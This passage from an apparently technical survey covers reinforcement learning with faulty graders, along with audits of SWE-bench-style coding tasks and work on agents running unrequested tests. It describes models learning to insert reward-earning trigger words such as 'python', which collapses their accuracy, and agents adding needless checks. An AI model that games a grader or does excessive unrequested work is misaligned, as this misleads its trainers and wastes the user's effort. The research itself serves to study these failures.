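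"Delay" also describes only accuracy. The correct grader ignores language, so its accuracy curve eventually looks normal even though the model now answers English questions in Chinese. A benchmark that scored only the numerical answers would miss this side effect.

The models could find a rule that almost no rollout satisfied because it applied to every sum, so any of the 256 rollouts in a batch could satisfy it. If one rollout in 1,000 were both correct and in acceptable language, such a rollout would appear about once every four steps, and reinforcing it would make acceptable language more likely on all later sums. If a convention with the same pass rate applied to only one task, the four rollouts for that task would have only a 0.4% chance of including a pass, and no other task would benefit.

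The reward's push toward matching is not strong enough to explain why the language changed so much sooner than the arithmetic improved. With a solve rate of about 20%, the ratio (1 − c)/(1 − s) makes that push at most 1.25 times the push toward solving. A more likely reason is that a model can change its language more easily than its skill at decimal arithmetic. The two-factor model ignores this difference because it gives each ability a single parameter and assumes that both parameters respond equally to a push.

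Gupta and Joshi mention a less artificial example of the same adaptation, in which models learned to append a box to their answers to pass Math-Verify, a widely used mathematics grader. This is a harmless shared convention, and the models learned it through training even though it was not in the prompt.

Egashira and colleagues state that if a grader rejects every answer from some domain, training on that domain can at most plateau, because no rollout gives a useful signal. They present this as a consequence of the method and did not run the experiment. Their case corresponds to a convention that the model never satisfies, however well it solves the tasks.

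### Why wrongly accepted answers did more damage

Accuracy plateaued in the runs that accepted wrong answers, unlike in the runs with planted rejections. When the grader accepted answers within a tolerance of the true value, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. From then on nearly every rollout passed, so most groups had zero advantage and accuracy stopped improving. When the password was "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy also plateaued.

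With "python" as the password, accuracy collapsed, because rewarding the word reinforced a whole way of answering that got arithmetic wrong. The model wrote Python-like code followed by supposed output containing an arbitrary number, rather than inserting the word into a normal solution. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such rollout gave −33.054.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two passwords with a quantity they call conditional advantage. To compute it for a trigger t, they take all the rollouts that contain t, work out the advantage that each would have received from the correct grader, and average:

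C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y)

S_t is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is rollout y's advantage under the correct grader. Rollouts with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their groups if C(t) is positive, and worse if it is negative.

They then tested the idea with three-word phrases as passwords. From 10,240 rollouts of the untrained OLMo model, they kept phrases that occurred in 5–15% of responses, and they trained a separate model for each of roughly 60 phrases. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

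| Phrase that earned the reward | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the last row, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared, since correct rollouts earned the reward without it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were common or rare, and accuracy reached a plateau. The outcome also depends on what the model already writes. In a separate run that started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python", training proceeded as if the grader had no such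 fault.

Egashira and colleagues used conditional advantage only for wrongly accepted answers, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to hidden conventions. A password is enough to earn the reward, but a required field name earns it only with a correct solution. If a convention has a negative conditional advantage, meaning it appears mostly in poor rollouts, requiring it therefore makes passes rarer but does not reward the poor rollouts. This agrees with the experiment, where none of the rejection rules caused a collapse.

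Real graders may have both faults. In one combined run, the grader rejected correct answers in English and accepted wrong ones that contained "Certainly". It rejected responses that met both conditions. Qwen was only delayed, because its Chinese answers did not contain "Certainly", but OLMo collapsed completely under the same grader. Whether an unstated requirement protects a model from a loophole thus depends on how the model learns to meet it.

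The main patterns held across three random seeds, for Dr. GRPO and another training variant, and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model in shorter runs. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly found that five newer methods, including *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO, did no better than plain GRPO when half the answer labels in mathematics training were wrong. The choice of variant seems to matter little, but the task is a bigger limitation because adding decimals takes one short response and involves no files, tools or neighbouring code from which a model could infer a convention.

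### Leaving out how much checking the user wants

Luo and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary agent training. They study over-defence, which means defensive work beyond what a task requires, such as running a test again on code that has not changed. They built 368 tasks from 34 open-source Python and Go repositories, and most tasks have two versions that differ only in the instruction. There are three main types:

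- **Run a test once.** One version names a test and asks the agent to just run it and report. The other is "See whether the tests pass now and tell me the result."
- **Run a test several times.** One version says two or three times, and the other says "a few times".
- **Edit a list.** One version asks the agent to add an entry and then run a named test. The other omits the sentence about the test.

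A rollout earned a reward of 1 only if it left the repository in the right state and a rule-based checker found neither excessive work nor a missing check. When the task stated how much work to do, anything beyond that counted as excessive. When it didn't, the checker applied limits the agent never saw, which ruled out running the whole test suite, exceeding a set number of test runs, and adding extras such as unrequested code checks.

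The two versions thus have different rules as well as different instructions. The difference in rules cannot explain why rollouts failed more often under the shorter instruction, because its rules are more lenient in nearly every respect, and a rollout that ran the right test the stated number of times and stopped would pass under both. The single-run tasks still complicate the comparison, because their shorter instruction also leaves out which test to run, so the agent has to look for one.

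Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO for 12 rounds, usually with six rollouts per task version. An appendix table gives the number of groups in which all rewards were identical and the number in which all were zero. The other two rows below were calculated by subtraction.

| Outcome of the group | Amount stated | Amount omitted |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts failed | 8 (1%) | 319 (56%) |
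| All rollouts passed | 422 (74%) | 86 (15%) |
| Mixed | 138 (24%) | 163 (29%) |
| Total | 568 | 568 |

Omitting the amount raised the share of groups with no passing rollout from 1% to 56%. But the share of zero-advantage groups, which give no training signal, only fell from 76% to 71%. In most groups, every rollout passed when the amount was stated and every rollout failed when it was omitted, and both outcomes produce zero advantage. A trainer who monitored only the share of zero-advantage groups would have missed the problem.

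The effect was also uneven. Among tasks that asked the agent to run tests, omitting the requirement left 208 of 348 Python groups and 111 of 134 Go groups with no passing rollout. All 86 groups for editing tasks had at least one. The model's habits probably explain the difference. When asked whether "the tests" pass, it often ran all of them, which the checker forbids. After adding an entry to a list in an editing task, it had less reason to do something forbidden.

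The right amount was hard to infer even for much stronger models. Luo and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 on 48 test tasks from repositories that were not used in training. These models broke the rules in 2.6% to 21.4% of runs when the instruction stated the amount, and in 64.0% to 97.9% when it did not. The models were not obviously wrong to do so, since running the full suite is a reasonable response to a request to see whether the tests pass. Two of the authors labelled runs without seeing the checker's verdicts and mostly agreed with it. Because they applied the same written rules, their agreement is evidence that the checker follows those rules but doesn't show that users would want them.

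Training did not reduce excessive work on test tasks that omitted the amount. The share of runs with excessive work was 59.4% before training, 63.5% after four rounds, 57.3% after eight and 64.6% after twelve. The 95% confidence interval for the overall change runs from a fall of 2.1 percentage points to a rise of 12.5. When the task stated the amount, violations were rare throughout, at 5.2% before training and 3.7% after.

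The result shows how little usable signal remained after 6,883 rollouts, but it doesn't prove that group-relative training cannot teach such a norm. Across all 12 rounds, the shorter instructions produced only 163 mixed groups, whereas the arithmetic experiment sampled 32,000 groups in each full run. More training might have produced a change.

### Many unstated choices in one rollout

Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call silent forks, which are points in a rollout where the agent can take a proportionate or an excessive action and the task succeeds equally often either way. After a test has passed, for example, the agent can submit its work or run the test again. At 316 of the 317 forks where a successful rollout first became excessive, neither option changed the repository. If the reward depends only on the final state, every action at such a point has the same expected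 reward, so the point contributes nothing to the update.

Choosing between `ok` and `success` as a status word is a silent fork in the same sense, provided that the grader ignores the wording. A grader that requires one of the words makes the choice count. But it still gives a single reward to the whole rollout, and the rollout must get every such choice right. If there are m choices and the model makes choice i acceptably with probability p_i, independently of the others, a rollout that otherwise succeeds passes with probability

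ρ = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_m

Small risks accumulate quickly over many choices. If the model makes each choice acceptably 80% of the time, ten choices give a pass rate ρ of 11%, and by the earlier formula about half of groups of six are mixed. With twenty choices, the pass rate is 1.2% and only 7% of groups are mixed.

The counts from training are consistent with this. Among groups with the shorter instruction, 26% had no pass when the median rollout had at most four commands, 74% when it had five to eight, and 67% when it had nine to fifteen. Length may be partly an effect rather than a cause, though, because superfluous checks add commands to a rollout. It is also doubtful that each command adds an independent risk of failure, since a model that habitually runs the full suite fails because of that one habit.

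The proposed alternative, ForkDPO, gives feedback on individual choices. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train a model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. ForkDPO replays a successful rollout up to the first excessive action and samples 12 alternatives from that point, called a fork. The first alternative that the checker accepts becomes the preferred response, and the excessive action becomes the rejected one. The model produced an acceptable alternative at 264 of the 317 forks. For the other 53, ForkDPO uses the submission step from another rollout that did no excessive work.

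More pairs train the opposite behavior, completing a required check before submission. They are necessary because in an earlier, smaller experiment without them, as many as 11.9% of runs on one test set skipped the check.

On the 48 test tasks with the amount omitted, ForkDPO reduced the rate of excessive work from 70.3% to 58.9%. Training on pairs from randomly chosen points reduced it only to 67.7%, which suggests that the location of the feedback matters. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because Luo and colleagues report very different rates for the model before training, 70.3% in the evaluation used as ForkDPO's baseline and 59.4% in the pre-GRPO evaluation, which used half as many runs. Both the gain and the discrepancy are mainly in excessive work other than full-suite runs, which was 16.7% in the first baseline, 5.2% in the second and 6.3% after ForkDPO. Full-suite runs,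 the most common violation, stayed above 50% under every method.

ForkDPO also depends on the model being able to produce the required action within a few attempts. Stopping after one test run is easy to sample, but a function name that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts would appear among 12 samples only about 1% of the time.

### A different requirement in every task

Neither experiment tests conventions that apply to only one task. Egashira and colleagues applied a single rule to every sum, so success on one sum helped on all the others. They also used each sum only once, so the model could not have learned a rule specific to one sum by repetition. Luo and colleagues' norm also recurs across tasks, since an agent can nearly always satisfy it by avoiding the full suite and stopping early.

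The phrase "a few times" is the closest they come to a one-off convention. It stands for an unstated limit of three test runs in tasks whose other version says two, and four in tasks whose other version says three. An agent cannot tell from the text which limit applies, but it can satisfy both by stopping after two or three runs.

A direct test would plant a different arbitrary requirement in each task, such as a new field name, and compare the result with training on the same tasks with the requirements stated. Gupta and Joshi describe no such experiment in their survey, which covers work up to September 2026, and a brief search also found none. Their survey lists no training study of graders for agents. Of the 46 studies in it that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

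The closest substitute uses wrong answer labels in mathematics. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced the correct label on some of them. In one condition the false label was a string the model was unlikely ever to write, and in the other it was a wrong answer the model had just produced. The target was therefore arbitrary and differed from problem to problem. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8 before this training.

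| Share of problems with a false label | Model is unlikely to write the label | Model does write the label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

A label that the model never writes produces the same rewards as a convention it never meets, because every rollout fails, including the correct ones. Such labels reduced the improvement considerably, but the model still finished well above its starting point even when they made up 90% of the data. This supports the prediction that one-off conventions the model never meets mainly waste training.

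These labels may do more than reduce the number of usable problems. Training on 4,000 problems, half of them with labels of this type, gave a score of 40.5. Training on 800 problems with 10% false labels gave 44.5, even though the larger set had nearly three times as many usable problems. The KL penalty in the training objective still acts when every rollout in a group fails, and it may have contributed. Variation between runs could also explain the difference.

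Yang and colleagues found that a model's improvement carries over to mislabelled problems. In one run, half the problems had false labels that matched answers the model wrote. The accuracy of its most common answer still rose above 60% on both the correctly and incorrectly labelled problems before the mislabelled set began to lag. By the same mechanism, training on other tasks could raise a model's solve rate on a task whose unstated convention it never matches, even while its rollouts on that task kept failing the grader.

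The condition in which the model does write the false label is a poor guide to one-off conventions because it rewards wrong answers, which a hidden convention never does. Mixed groups under one-off conventions therefore remain untested. In such a group, one correct solution scores higher than the others because it uses a name that appears in no other task.

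## Audits of how often real tasks hide a requirement

How much hidden conventions matter depends on how many real tasks have one. Several teams have estimated this share, mostly for coding tasks that pair a description from an open-source project with tests written by the project's developers. Their estimates range from about 15% to about 60% of tasks, and much of the spread comes from which tasks each team examined and what it counted as a fault.

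### SWE-bench and the tasks that models fail

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an audit of 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three software developers from a pool of 93 rated each task. In 61.1% of tasks, at least one of the three saw a serious risk that the tests would reject valid solutions. In 38.3%, at least one considered the description seriously underspecified.

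One such task came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In the issue, someone reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, a solution must issue a deprecation warning with exact wording, including the version in which the argument stopped working and the version in which it will be removed. The developers agreed on that wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

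The 61.1% is probably too high, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each task. If three reviewers each independently objected to 27% of tasks, at least one of them would object to 61%. OpenAI concedes that the filter was likely overzealous, but it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained. It published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified.

Even this screening left many hidden conventions in place. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

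| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious fault | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

The pylint task, whose tests import `get_annotation`, belongs in the first row. The SymPy task, whose tests cover two faults that its description omits, belongs in the second. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) adds a case from the web framework Django. The issue reports a crash on an out-of-range year, but the tests require the code to return the string `0-0-0`, which the issue never mentions.

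The same paper warns against applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, since the 138 tasks are a selected hard subset. The first two rows contain 75 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which gives a rough estimate of 15% for the whole. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so it must nearly always match any hidden conventions they contain. The 15% therefore depends on the model. A weaker model might miss more conventions, and a later one may match more, as GPT-5.2 did when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

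### SWE-Bench Pro and what the surrounding code reveals

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) notes that SWE-Bench Pro added structured requirements and interface specifications to its task descriptions so that a correct fix would not fail because of a misnamed function.

OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In the first, agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this review found 249, or 34.1%.

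The agents could search the repository for code that resolved an apparent ambiguity, run the tests, and look for failures that many attempts had in common. OpenAI had them investigate each task several times before the researcher judged it. The engineers formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the developers' solution before they read the pipeline's analysis. Seeing the solution first may have made some requirements look more obvious than they were, but the engineers still judged more tasks broken than the agents did.

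OpenAI's "broken" tasks include those with misleading prompts or tests that check too little, as well as those with hidden conventions. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in the category of tests that check too little, and the engineers put 9.4% there. If each task counts once, under its main fault, then overly strict tests, prompts that omit a requirement and misleading prompts account for 23.3% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 24.7% by the engineers'. The two groups therefore nearly agree on the total, about a quarter of the tasks, but they assigned a task to the same category in only 74% of cases.

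A stricter standard of evidence gives a lower figure. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro that excludes only tasks with published evidence against them. The exclusions include 109 tasks from a public audit, or 14.9% of the benchmark. Specification problems could be demonstrated mechanically in 83 of these tasks, and models from two families both flagged the other 26 as underspecified.

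Some models can still pass a broken task. OpenAI reports pass rates of up to 80.3% on the benchmark, although its agents flagged all but 72.6% of the tasks as broken. Loose tests can account for at most 4.1 points of this 7.7-point difference, so models must also pass some tasks with the other faults.

### Training sets built from repositories

Builders of training sets collect tasks from repositories in much the same way, but they rarely have people check each one. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audits SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 Python tasks. SWE-Gym's builders had verified only that the original code fails the tests and the developers' fix passes them.

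Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every individual check in the tests that a fix must pass. If either model suspected that a check could reject a correct fix, each wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a fix that the model that wrote it considered reasonable. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they usually reviewed each other's fixes and debated, which cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that went through this step. Anything a programmer could infer from the repository, such as a naming convention, did not count as a flaw.

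By this method, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged, or 55%, have a test that rejects correct fixes. About half of these tasks test for behaviour that the issue does not request. About a fifth require an unspecified interface, about a fifth an exact string, and about a fifth an arbitrary design choice. One task can have several of these faults.

Both models upheld 963 of the verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. In one contested task, from the medical imaging library MONAI, the issue reports that a conversion function adds a dimension to zero-dimensional arrays, but the test also passes the function the plain integer 5. One model judged integers to be outside the scope of the issue. The other pointed out that the issue explains the root cause with an integer example, so a fix that handles only arrays leaves the problem unsolved.

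Running an alternative fix proves that the tests depend on the disputed detail, but the judgement that the fix is a reasonable reading of the task still comes from a model. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of the 45 flagged assertions tested a detail the task left open. Among 30 assertions the models had not flagged, one researcher found three that did so and the other found one.

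Human annotators in an earlier project, PAIChecker, marked about 39% of 1,875 SWE-Gym tasks as having tests or fixes that go beyond the issue. The models' audit flagged about 54% of the same tasks, so the 55% figure may be somewhat high. But even the human figure is far above the 15% estimated for SWE-bench Verified, which had been screened.

Adding the missing information is a more direct check. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 154 tasks before and after adding the unstated requirement to the description. On average, the model passed 2.1 more of its eight attempts after the change. On 92 unchanged tasks, a second measurement gave the same average as the first. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the tests required an exact error message that the description did not give. Adding that message raised the model's passes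 from zero to seven.

The audit also shows that the result depends strongly on which tasks the auditors choose. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The models that rated the assertions did not see the pass rates. PAIChecker's human labels show a similar gap, 61% against 21%, in the larger pool the sample came from. An audit that starts from failures, like OpenAI's study of 138 tasks, will find a much higher rate than an audit of the whole collection.

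*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks, with a single, smaller model as judge. The 17,861 tasks came from three training collections, and all had passed the standard execution checks. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct patches that differed from the developers', and scored them with the grader used in training. The tests were too loose if a wrong patch passed and too strict if a correct one failed.

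Liu and colleagues discarded a task when the hidden convention was a particular implementation, and rewrote the issue when it was sensible behaviour the issue had left out. One discarded task came from an issue reporting that the help text of Microsoft's Azure Linux agent omits a flag. The test requires the function that prints this text to return it as a string, so a fix that adds the flag to the printed text gets no reward. One rewritten issue, from the project generator Cookiecutter, originally asked for existing files to survive when a hook, a small script that runs during generation, fails. The tests also require the files to survive when an undefined variable stops generation. A fix for only the stated case passes one of the three tests.

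The table adds these two groups together and compares them with the tasks that have loose tests.

| Training collection | Tasks judged | Hidden convention | Tests too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 17.4% | 28.1% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 32.0% | 21.8% |
| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 22.8% | 35.5% |
| All three | 17,861 | 24.5% | 30.0% |

The hidden-convention column is probably an undercount, because each task received only one verdict. A task rejected for loose tests could also have had tests that enforced a requirement its issue left out. However, the records of what each patch did come from the judging model, and nobody independently reran the patches to check them.

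SWE-rebench V2 has the highest share of hidden conventions, even though its builders, Badertdinov and colleagues, kept a task only if three language models all rated the issue text as adequate for implementation. An issue can seem complete and still omit something the tests require. Scale-SWE's builders instead had a model write each description from the tests. Liu and colleagues needed to add a missing requirement to only 4.8% of Scale-SWE's tasks, the lowest share of the three, but they still rejected 18.1% for demanding a particular implementation.

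Loose tests were the more common fault in two of the three collections. Gupta and Joshi cite independent evidence for one of them, R2E-Gym, where an automated attacker got a known-incorrect patch past the tests in at least 25.0% of tasks, close to the 28.1% in the table. OpenAI's audits found proportionally fewer loose tests, perhaps because they relied more on failures, and a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

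The two faults also occur together. Among the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept for one training set, 432 had at least one passing patch from the untrained model. In 224 of those tasks, at least one passing patch broke behaviour that had worked before. Removing strict tests therefore does not leave a set of accurate graders.

These audits cover only public repositories. The rates could be higher or lower in the private tasks that AI laboratories build or buy.

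### Generated tasks and mathematics graders

Language models that write tasks from scratch also leave requirements out. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) describes a system that builds new tasks to diagnose why agents fail. Over 1,451 rounds of building, 349 drafts failed execution checks like those SETA uses, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed them.

In 255 rounds, or 18%, the reviewer found that the grader imposed an unstated requirement. In 220 rounds, or 15%, the instruction omitted a rule needed to solve the task. The two groups can overlap, so adding them could overstate the total. The most common fault was again leniency, with 565 rounds in which a shortcut could earn the reward. These rates describe drafts, and a rejected draft could return for up to four more rounds, so one task may be counted several times.

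GPT-5.6-sol both built and reviewed the tasks, but in separate sessions. Shen and colleagues found that an agent that had just written a task's tests and solution consistently missed ambiguity in its own instruction, because it treated its own conventions as obvious. Using a fresh session may therefore matter more than using a different model, although neither team compared the two directly.

Mathematics graders are easier to measure because the correct answer is usually known. They extract a final answer and compare it with a reference, so their hidden requirements mostly concern notation and format. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average (their recall). Almost all the answers these graders accept are correct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted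 no wrong ones. For general science questions, recall falls to 35% to 58%.

In the two-factor model, recall corresponds to the match rate. With a match rate of 90% and a solve rate of 60%, the ratio (1 − c)/(1 − s) is 0.25, so solving gets four times the push of matching. The typical mathematics grader is therefore a much milder case than a coding task where only one rollout in twenty happens to use the required name.

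Another figure in the survey looks worse but has a different denominator: of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a grader that accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects all the wrong ones makes 28 rejections. Eight of those, or 29%, are correct answers.

Much of the graders' strictness comes from their configuration. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of the answers. A published recall figure may therefore not apply to another training run, even one that uses the same library.

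Gupta and Joshi also caution that nearly all such rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas a model's outputs change during training. The rejection rate may vary with difficulty, as it did in SWE-Gym. One grader that works without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

### How much flawed tasks contribute to training

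Most audits only count faults, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues also trained models on the tasks. They ran GRPO three times on the same 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, with eight rollouts per group, and traced where the training signal came from. Of 3,840 groups, 2,365 were mixed.

Flawed tasks, whose tests reject some correct fixes, made up 11.1% of the groups when counting only those the model had never solved before training. They supplied only 0.9% of the mixed groups, which are the only groups that can teach the model anything. These tasks mostly wasted computation, as the algebra predicts when no rollout matches the hidden convention. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups, or 12.2% counting only verdicts that both auditing models upheld. The hidden convention did not necessarily separate passes from failures in all of those groups, because some rollouts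 also fail the stated task.

They then trained the same model on 512 tasks that passed the audit, matched to the original set in size and difficulty. The table gives the percentage of attempts on two benchmarks that solved the task, averaged over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
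| Original SWE-Gym tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on the original tasks still improved the model's score on SWE-bench Verified but not on SWE-Bench Pro. Training on the audited tasks instead produced gains that were 2.4 and 2.7 points larger, respectively. On each benchmark, the gains from individual runs overlapped between the two task sets, but every audited run had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than every original run. With one model and three runs per set, this is moderate evidence that strict tests lower the final result, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

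The comparison also doesn't show why the audited set trained a better model. That set had fewer tasks that reward an arbitrary detail, but its hard tasks were also more often solvable, and they supplied 6.9% of its mixed groups, compared with 2.6% for the hard tasks in the original set. The gain could come from removing misleading rewards, from replacing tasks that taught nothing with hard tasks that taught something, or from both. Liu and colleagues also found that audited tasks trained a better model, but their comparison set included tasks with loose or irrelevant tests, so their result is even weaker evidence about hidden conventions in particular.

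## What groups of real rollouts look like when the grader is too strict

A hidden convention can steer training only if some rollout in a group satisfies it, which depends on how much the rollouts differ. If a model writes `ok` in one report out of ten and `success` in the rest, a group of 16 will probably contain both words. If it always writes `success` for that task, a larger group only adds copies of the same failure. Measurements on mathematics answers suggest that a strict grader often gives every rollout in a group the same score.

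### How a grader's errors cluster

Xin had Qwen2.5-1.5B generate eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and scored them with four rule-based graders. The strictest compares the answer with the reference character by character, and the most lenient also accepts equivalent fractions, decimals and percentages. Xin then calculated how strongly the errors cluster within groups:

ρ = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) · MS_W)

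MS_B measures how much the error rate varies between groups, MS_W measures how much errors vary among rollouts in the same group, and k is the group size. The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors fall at random across groups, and 1 if the grader misjudges either all or none of the rollouts in each group. Xin's estimate of ρ is 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56.

Suppose a grader misjudges a quarter of all answers. If its errors were independent, the chance of it misjudging a rollout would still be 25% after it misjudged the previous one. With a correlation of 0.53 between errors, that chance rises to 0.25 + 0.53 × 0.75, or about 65%.

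The effective sample size expresses the same clustering as a number of rollouts:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

Eight answers to one problem therefore give roughly as much information about the grader's overall error rate as 1.7 answers to unrelated problems.

The clustering depends heavily on the form of the answer. The table gives the correlation for each form, with preliminary figures for a 7-billion-parameter model.

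| Form of the answer | Groups (1.5B) | Correlation (1.5B) | Correlation (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent or degree sign | 109 | 0.00 | – |
| Unit written as text | 2,444 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trailing space | 1,723 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Large number | 243 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
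| Square root | 270 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

A likely explanation is that a stray space or a unit appears in some rollouts and not others, whereas the problem largely determines whether the answer is a fraction or an interval. A rule about units would then tend to produce mixed groups, from which a model can learn the rule, while a rule about intervals would tend to reject all the rollouts in a group or none. The estimates in rows with few groups are unreliable. For example, the estimate for large numbers was 0 when Xin had 29 groups and 0.66 when Xin had 243.

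Over all answer forms, the correlation for the 7B model was 0.66, which gives an effective sample size of 1.43. Xin calls this comparison exploratory because it covers only about 6,500 groups, has no confidence interval and uses a compressed version of the larger model. Xin also relates it to a finding that stronger models write correct answers in more varied forms. That would raise the correlation only if the forms varied between problems, since variety within a group would lower it.

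Xin cautions that differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of the correlation. If the model is fixed and the grader always gives the same text the same verdict, the eight rollouts for a prompt are independent draws, so all the correlation must come from differences between prompts. It is unclear how much comes from difficulty and how much from the form of the answer. People also labelled only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 answers, and Xin's correlation is based on the graders' verdicts rather than these labels. The paper does not explain how it separated wrong rejections from deserved ones among the unlabelled answers. If some deserved rejections counted as errors, difficulty would account for even more of the correlation.

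Names and wording can vary more than mathematical notation, but the evidence on how much models vary them is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models often repeat phrases word for word when they answer the same open-ended prompt several times, and that different models' answers also overlap. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same prompt score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed the threshold for convergence, although ordinary pairs exceed it two to three times as often.

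Training may reduce the variety further. In a toy experiment with three correct outputs, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows GRPO concentrating on the one the model was most likely to produce at the start. If the same happens to a model's naming habits, the model will match unusual conventions less often as training goes on.

### Why more rollouts may not help

Two hypothetical collections contain tasks that the model solves in 60% of rollouts, and both have an average match rate of 5%. In the first, every task has a match rate of 5%. In the second, a tenth of the tasks have a match rate of 50% and the rest have a match rate of zero. Applying the mixed-group formula to each task separately gives the following shares of mixed groups.

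| Rollouts per group | Every task has c = 5% | A tenth have c = 50%, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% | 9% |
| 16 | 39% | 10% |
| 64 | 86% | 10% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 10% |

In the first collection, a group nearly always contains a match if it is large enough. In the second, eight rollouts are enough to get a match on almost every task that can produce one, and additional rollouts on the other 90% of tasks are wasted. The average match rate is 5% in both collections, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

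The within-group correlation of matches in the second collection is (0.5 − 0.05)/0.95, or 0.47, close to the figure Xin found for grader errors. A smoother spread of match rates can give the same correlation, so this doesn't show that most of Xin's problems have a match rate of zero. The correlation also doesn't justify using the effective sample size in the mixed-group formula, because the effective size measures how well a group estimates an average over all tasks, not how likely it is to contain a pass. For groups of eight in this collection, the effective size is 1.85, which would predict 5.3% mixed groups instead of 9%.

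Real collections usually fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows how the benefit of repeated attempts depends on the spread of success rates. The chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k for a single problem, but the average over many problems falls only as a power of k if enough of them have success rates near zero. If the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), this average falls like k^(−b). When rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the share of all-fail groups is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 11% for groups of eight and 6% for groups of 16. When b is 1/2, halving the share of all-fail groups requires groups four times as large.

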